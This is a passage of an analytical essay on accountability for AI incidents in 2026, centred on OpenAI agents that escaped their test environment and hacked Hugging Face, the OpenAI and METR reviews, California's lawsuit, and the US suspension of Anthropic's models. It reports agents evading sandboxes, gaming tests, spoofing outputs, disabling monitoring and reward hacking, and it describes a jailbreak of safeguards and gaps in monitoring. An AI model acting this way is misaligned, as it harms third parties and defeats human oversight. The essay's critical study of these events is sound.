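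California has since tried to limit how far companies judge their own compliance. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a system for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for its evidence on autonomy and its reasons for reading its safety framework as it did. But an auditor checking a company's compliance with its own framework cannot fault the company for omitting a safeguard that the framework never required.

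## What the reviews of the Hugging Face attack found

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a model that had caused no known harm. Five months later, OpenAI's models attacked another company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is one copy of a model, working through a task by itself.)

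Two reviews appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They describe in detail what the agents did, but give much less information about why people at OpenAI ran the tests as they did and restarted them after a security incident.

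### The decisions under review

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. Most were copies of a research model that the company never planned to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

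OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block help with hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. That is a sound reason for removing the filters, but it does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, since software that only watches a model does not lower its score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that the company already had software to flag misconduct in a model's written reasoning. It used the software on many of its largest training runs, but not on these tests.

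The second decision came on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The new round involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

Nobody outside OpenAI could object to either decision. Both were about internal testing, for which SB 53 requires no public report, and Hugging Face did not learn until July 20 that OpenAI's agents might be involved.

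### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What OpenAI could still have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave each other messages, then reach the internet without permission | An internal team, by late May | The training of the research model, and everything after it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to the tests and a message board | On-call staff, who advise that the test run need not stop | The test run, a week before it caused an outage |
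| July 5–6 | After the outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and rebuild it | Security responders and their leaders, who by OpenAI's account did not grasp the message board's existence or importance | The restart |
| July 7 | The tests resume | Whoever approved the restart | The whole attack on Hugging Face |
| July 8–13 | Agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on July 13 | The attack, at any point before it ended |
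| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to halt the tests and, a day later, to connect them with the attack | OpenAI's security staff, then Hugging Face | Only further damage |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | Later tests and training |
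| August 26 | Both reviews appear | The public, which learns of the signs in May and June | Later training and releases |

OpenAI's first chance to intervene came in late May. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by then the company knew its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but OpenAI has not said whom that team told.

An even earlier sign may have appeared in May. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the company's servers as early as May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that researchers had found no evidence of a breach at that stage. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but its technical report describes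 only an agent that used an exposed credential to look for a file.

The June 27 decision is harder to explain. On-call staff had identified the message board and seen that agents were using an internal service to move through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the staff's advice, though they may have thought that a hacking test was bound to set off alarms. OpenAI describes the episode in the body of its technical report but omits it from the closing table of key events and the accompanying blog post.

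Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what the on-call staff had found. Responders blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Within about a day of the restart, agents found another way onto the internet, and they soon set up a new message board.

Even without knowing about the message board, the responders had evidence that agents in a supposedly closed environment had created an unauthorized account and gained administrator control. OpenAI has since conceded that when the tests resumed, it did not yet understand the broader implications of the board and the internet access. Resuming without that understanding is better evidence of haste than the two-day gap. The company has not said whether a deadline influenced the restart.

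OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. On July 17, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. On July 19, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

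OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favorable, because by then the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

### Two reviews with different limits

METR's report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But METR's report covers a shorter period and fewer questions.

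| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Company staff, with outside lawyers and advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood |
| Period | April to July | June 26 to July 13, with almost all the evidence from July 7 or later |
| Main evidence | The company's own systems, logs and training records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
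| Funding | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models |
| Left out | A full account of how staff handled the early signs, which OpenAI is reviewing separately | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the company's investigation and its planned fixes |

OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior. METR had proposed close versions of six in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

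METR found that impossible tasks in the ExploitGym test drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI chose the test and gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, so the test's flaws only partly excuse the company.

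METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and went from one foothold to high-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

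The reviews differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym," and in August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's August blog post partly supports this, since it describes agents that kept attacking days after finding the right answer. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already had them.

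The reviews also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false outputs in at least 96 (about 7 percent) of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. All were small, obvious tests, such as a command that returned "SPOOFTEST" instead of the expected result. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received, but neither review addresses whether they do. This matters because OpenAI now relies more heavily on monitoring. METR saw little sign of the agents trying to disguise their reasoning, which is the monitors' best source of evidence.

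OpenAI also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behavior that led to the attack. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but METR's agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training.

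### How independent was the outside review?

METR's team expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited it back to look at more data. This suggests that OpenAI cooperated well. However, the investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

The team had too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one summary, Sol did not make clear that an agent's attempt to alter Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

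OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also said it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

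Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, were divided. One objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, since the agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on dates the review was not allowed to cover. Another argued that the review was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and the reviewers need the company's goodwill for future access. This reader wanted investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. A third thought the report had many gaps but was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

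That third view is fair about the agents' behavior, because METR corrected OpenAI's account of the motive and found tampering that OpenAI's report had played down. But METR had no mandate to ask why staff let the June test continue or who approved the July restart, even though both decisions fell within the dates it could examine. OpenAI is reviewing its own response to the early signs, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most to accountability.

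### The employees' warnings

The most direct evidence of haste is a New York Times article from September 29, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. It reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to happen as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

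The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, said it had seen the messages. OpenAI's technical report, published a month before the article, does not mention them.

This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence about GPT-4o's shortened tests. In the Hugging Face case, employees warned about monitoring, and OpenAI itself concluded that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time, whereas the GPT-4o tests did not cover the kind of harm the families allege.

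However, the article does not establish that the deadline caused the attack. It gives no exact date for the emails and does not say which tests they concerned. The research model, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release, so no launch date depended directly on its results. A launch deadline could still have affected the attack if OpenAI had delayed monitoring improvements that the research model's tests also needed. METR could not examine whether the research model would have contributed to commercial products, for example by generating training data.

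OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had acted immediately on flaws found by outside researchers. He added that OpenAI recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In his quoted comments, he did not address the executives' reply to the two employees.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the missed signs "could have triggered an earlier response." In the blog post published the same day, it went further and admitted a mistake, saying that they "should have."

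### Had a model already reached the "Critical" level?

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, critics argued that the attack showed that one of its models was at the Critical level, at which the company's Preparedness Framework requires a halt.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) describes two ways for a model to qualify in cybersecurity. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

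Encode's Nathan Calvin thought the research model appeared to qualify, and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston agreed that a plain reading supported this. Johnston conceded that the wording on severity left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been serious enough. The second definition has no severity condition. The agents were trying to pass a test and attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

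OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face was not well defended enough to count, or that the framework rates a single model, while hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries. METR found that the group reached some milestones that probably no agent would have reached alone. But a company can run hundreds of copies of a model as easily as one, so a rating that ignores cooperation would understate the danger.

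OpenAI made neither argument. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and on July 28 it promised to consider the incident under the framework once its review was complete. Neither its technical report nor its August 26 blog post gives a rating for the research model. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model on July 25, as a Critical rating would have required, but it did not say whether that requirement applied.

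Johnston also repeated the February complaint about misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had defended itself then by citing a lack of long-range autonomy, which would be hard to argue again for agents that had worked for days without direction. The company could instead argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment," the condition in its framework. To judge that argument, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had used the research model, but OpenAI removed that information, among other details, from METR's report.

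### Pauses, new safeguards and a cancelled release

OpenAI took some of its most drastic steps before either review was finished. It had blocked ExploitGym by July 20 and spent the following days locking away the research model and related models.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. Forlini (2026) reported the announcement on August 18 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." It also cited Astra's Critical cybersecurity rating and said Astra had played no part in the attack. Eight days later, it attributed the stricter safeguards to both the attack and Astra's abilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

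The new monitoring rules follow most clearly from OpenAI's own review, which identified the lack of monitoring as a cause. The company now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart.

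Safeguards are harder to trace to METR's work. The team gave OpenAI private drafts while the company was planning its response, so METR's findings may have had some influence. But METR's agreement did not allow it to assess the safeguards, and nobody independent tested them before OpenAI resumed some of its work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller process METR had wanted, in which companies would log incidents systematically and outsiders would investigate the causes of the worst ones.

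In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a search of older records had found other cases nobody had noticed. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The immediate cause of the pause was the new escape, not a recommendation in either August review.

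On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by the company's researchers. The model had also done poorly on alignment tests that OpenAI introduced after the attack, so the attack probably contributed indirectly to the decision.

OpenAI expected the new controls to add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training, and experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company chose to take on these expenses, so they were not a sanction.

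Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and full details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published many of the details and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted program for cyber defenders. It did not mention a grant of computing power in its published accounts.

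### Who answered for the decisions?

Neither review names the person who approved the July 7 restart, the staff who let the June test continue, or whoever decided to run the tests without reasoning monitors. OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work and approving its restart, which suggests nobody had clear responsibility for these choices in July. If so, this is a severe case of the problem of many hands, because even a full investigation might not find one person who both knew all the facts and made the decision.

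Publicly naming the on-call staff might not be fair. They gave advice about one alert, under rules others had written, and executives had more power to pay for better monitoring or delay the tests. OpenAI employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The Times did not report that either man received the two employees' emails or approved the restart.

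At a meeting with journalists on July 23, Brockman avoided questions, saying OpenAI was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report that followed covers the agents' actions almost minute by minute but quotes no executive and no record of a decision.

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review and could have demanded those records. The technical report describes the committee's role but gives none of its conclusions. After the Times article, the AI critic Gary Marcus called for replacing OpenAI's management and holding the board liable if it did nothing (Marcus 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). Neither review reports that anyone lost their position over the decisions.

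State officials can compel answers that METR could not. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the reviews appeared, and other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Investigators may be able to obtain the executives' emails and any written reasons for restarting the tests. California has since sued OpenAI, partly over how the company described its incidents to the public.

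## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's public account of its incidents

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and over what the company told the public about its testing. It was the first state lawsuit about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The state says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If both figures count the same thing, OpenAI described one attack at length in its voluntary reports but left out most of the other incidents.

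### The two legal claims

California sues under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief," meaning that it believes them but has not yet had to prove them.

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state has to identify a misleading statement but does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

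OpenAI's reports support part of this claim, because the company has conceded that it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning and that it missed earlier signs. OpenAI could reply that it never promised that kind of monitoring. The claim therefore depends on the wording of OpenAI's assurances and on what the company knew when it gave them.

The state also accuses OpenAI of letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK lists software repositories, websites and government databases among the targets, including non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. If the state relies on hacking laws, it may struggle, because those laws usually apply to people who knowingly gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. The state counters that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew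 the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

To prove public nuisance, the state has to show substantial and unreasonable harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. Developers need to test a model's hacking skills to know what it can do, but doing so without proper monitoring adds little value beyond saving time and money.

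OpenAI has a better argument about the harm. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, but these are possible future harms. The known intrusions affected far fewer people than an attack on a power grid would. OpenAI can also say that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, which leaves less for a court to correct.

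The state writes in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, an internal alert on July 19 led staff to make the connection, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. The state may be referring to Hugging Face's public announcement three days before the alert. In both versions, OpenAI noticed only after the attack had ended, so the discrepancy barely weakens the state's argument about monitoring.

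### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Press accounts of the lawsuit don't mention an SB 53 claim either, and none quotes a lawyer explaining the omission.

SB 53's duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, and no one has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but more narrowly than the Unfair Competition Law does.

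The older law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The state could ask to add an SB 53 claim if it finds evidence that OpenAI broke its framework.

### What the 80 and the 27 count

Bonta's office has described the larger number in more than one way. According to the complaint, as quoted by KPBS, OpenAI admitted that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing." In its statement announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents," according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

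These descriptions mean different things. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing else is out of control, but most people would not call that a cyberattack. The state also alleges that agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which might count as a loss of control even if it affected no outsider. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks.

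The number also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over several days, and the state counts this as one incident. Someone else might count the escape onto the internet, the message board and the intrusion into OpenAI's network as separate incidents. Without a list of the 80, outsiders cannot tell whether they include dozens of minor escapes or several more attacks as serious as the one in July.

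The state says OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. Some of these may not be among the 80, because that figure covers testing, while OpenAI has also disclosed misconduct by agents deployed inside the company. In early October, for example, it reported that such agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The difference between the two figures therefore does not prove that OpenAI hid 53 incidents.

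Still, the gap is large. KPBS reports that, according to the state, the 80 cases are also more than outside researchers have found on their own. Delay may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI has been searching through its models' past activity and might tell investigators about a case before it has finished checking it or notified the affected organization.

Disclosing only some incidents becomes deceptive if the company suggests that its list is complete or promises to disclose more than it does. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain," according to Reuters, as quoted by Mint. OpenAI could previously argue that it had never promised to publish every lapse, but it has since had to explain why a loss of control was serious enough to report to the state but not to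 the public.

OpenAI has not given that explanation in its published replies. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned activity. He cited its technical report, a separate independent report, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. In the statements quoted by the press, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or say how the company had arrived at it.

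### From a letter to a subpoena

Other states had begun by writing to OpenAI. In an August 4 letter on behalf of several of them, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated. Fifteen states joined the effort, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They asked OpenAI to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees who reported problems. Such a letter puts public pressure on a company, but the company can decide which questions to answer.

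Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, ordering OpenAI to appear on a set date with documents. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include its affiliates, so the company cannot withhold a document merely because another part of the group holds it. If a company resists a subpoena, the state can ask a judge to enforce it, and anyone who destroys the documents or lies about them risks punishment.

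Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records. Pusateri said OpenAI looked forward to continuing to work with the office. Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

By then, according to the state, OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's charge that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Seven weeks is a short time to search a large company's records, so the thin response might reflect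 slowness, a dispute over scope, or obstruction.

The word "external" matters more than the number of documents. Messages to outsiders can show what OpenAI told Hugging Face or other victims, but they are unlikely to show who approved the July 7 restart of the tests or what executives wrote to the employees who had warned them about monitoring. Those answers are in internal messages, which the state can now seek through discovery.

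The investigation has already revealed the number 80, which OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. But the public learned of it only because Bonta sued. If he had settled quietly or dropped the matter, the figure might have stayed in his files. Bonta's office is also seeking information that OpenAI does not control. It accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported.

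### The 2025 restructuring agreement

In 2025 Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, which left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Both are defendants in the new lawsuit. As part of the deal, Bonta signed a binding agreement that required OpenAI to make security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting.

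Critics thought he had asked for too little. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter that more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations sent him in May, two months before the attack. They said the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission, and urged him to revisit it because of evidence about OpenAI's governance from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

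If the committee reviewed the research model that carried out most of the attack, its papers should show an investigator what staff told it about the model's behavior and whether anyone asked about monitoring. If the committee did not review the model, Bonta could ask whether OpenAI had kept its side of the agreement. OpenAI might answer that the duty covers only models it plans to release. If so, the agreement would have the same gap as public reporting laws, which do not cover a model that stays inside the company.

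A claim that OpenAI broke the agreement might also be easier to prove than a public nuisance claim, because a judge would only have to compare the company's conduct with its promise. No such claim appears in press accounts of the lawsuit.

### What the state wants the court to order

California wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). It also wants court orders (injunctions) requiring the company to change its practices.

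The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If it instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

Profits are hard to calculate too, because OpenAI never sold the research model. The state might argue that the company gained by saving money on monitoring, or by launching other models sooner than it could have with proper safeguards. The extra computing that OpenAI's new controls require gives a rough idea of the savings, but a court would need evidence that the company profited from those savings.

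The injunctions could have the most effect on future decisions. They would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI says it is already doing much of this, but it can relax its own rules before a deadline. If it disobeyed a court order, it could be held in contempt.

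Florida has asked for more than California has. It sued in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, but in September 2026 it asked a court to bar new OpenAI models unless someone outside the company oversees them. PPC Land (2026) sets out the penalties and defendants in the original suit.

| | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Harm to ChatGPT's users | Loss of control during testing |
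| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 others not yet named |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $2,500 for each defendant |
| Order about future models | No new models without outside oversight | Monitoring and secure testing environments |

Lawsuits usually address what a company has already done. Florida's request would also create prior external review, by requiring OpenAI to involve an outsider before its next launch. California's proposed order would govern how OpenAI tests its models but leave the release decision to the company.

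To get the order before a trial, Florida would normally have to show that it is likely to win. The judge would also have to decide who should oversee OpenAI, what standard a model must meet and how quickly the overseer must respond. A ban on all new models is a broad remedy for harm done by particular versions of ChatGPT, and it could delay a safer replacement. Florida's request had not stopped OpenAI's launches by November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

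### Whether the lawsuit punishes candour

Pusateri complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem all the major laboratories have found in their own systems. This is partly true. KPBS reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

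But a common problem can still violate the law, and the state's case concerns how OpenAI handled it. California alleges that the company missed repeated signs and misled the public about its controls. A rival whose model also escaped did not necessarily do the same. Other companies may soon become targets too. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

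OpenAI's more troubling objection would be that it is being penalized for its openness. The state draws heavily on the company's own disclosures, including the October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This turns OpenAI's warnings to the public into evidence that it knew the danger.

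Publishing less would be risky for other AI companies, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. Unpublished documents can still be subpoenaed, and the deception claim concerns the gap between what OpenAI said and what it knew, which fuller disclosure would have narrowed. OpenAI also published both of the reports the state now cites after Bonta had opened his investigation, so the threat of legal action had not stopped it from publishing by early November.

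The greater danger is that companies will stop looking for incidents. OpenAI found some of its incidents by searching old records for cases that nobody had noticed. A company that never runs such a search has nothing to hand over and may look safer than one that counted 80. A lawsuit based on that count could discourage companies from searching unless the law also requires them to.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Airlines must report accidents, and US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still gather the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of an incident while leaving its earlier messages and decisions open to investigators. It should not protect false assurances to the public, because a company that expects immunity for them has less reason to be candid.

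## The US government's intervention in model releases in June 2026

In the cases described so far, nobody outside the company could stop the decision in advance, and most of the scrutiny came months later. In June 2026 the US government acted much faster, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release and then asking OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model. Officials explained little of this in public, which raises the question of who can hold the government to account when it reviews releases.

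### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

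Outsiders had tested Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the launch, which would mean that it reversed its decision within days.

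At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one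 case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but the result is still an answer to the specific charge, because withdrawing Fable 5 does little for security if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The government could reply that Fable 5 was a dangerous model behind a set of filters, so even a small gap in the filters might lead to a larger one.

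Restricting foreigners' access did not fit the problem well, because it does not repair a jailbreak. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using the same technique. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export.

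The order looks rushed by the standard that applies to companies. Officials acted before giving Anthropic written evidence, and a few days of testing could have shown whether other models had the same abilities. They may have had good reason to act first, because attackers could have exploited a real gap during testing. But nobody can judge that reasoning without a public record of it, and the government had not released even the order itself when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

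Some critics suspected that the order to Anthropic was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A June analysis in Lawfare noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

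### What changed before the models returned

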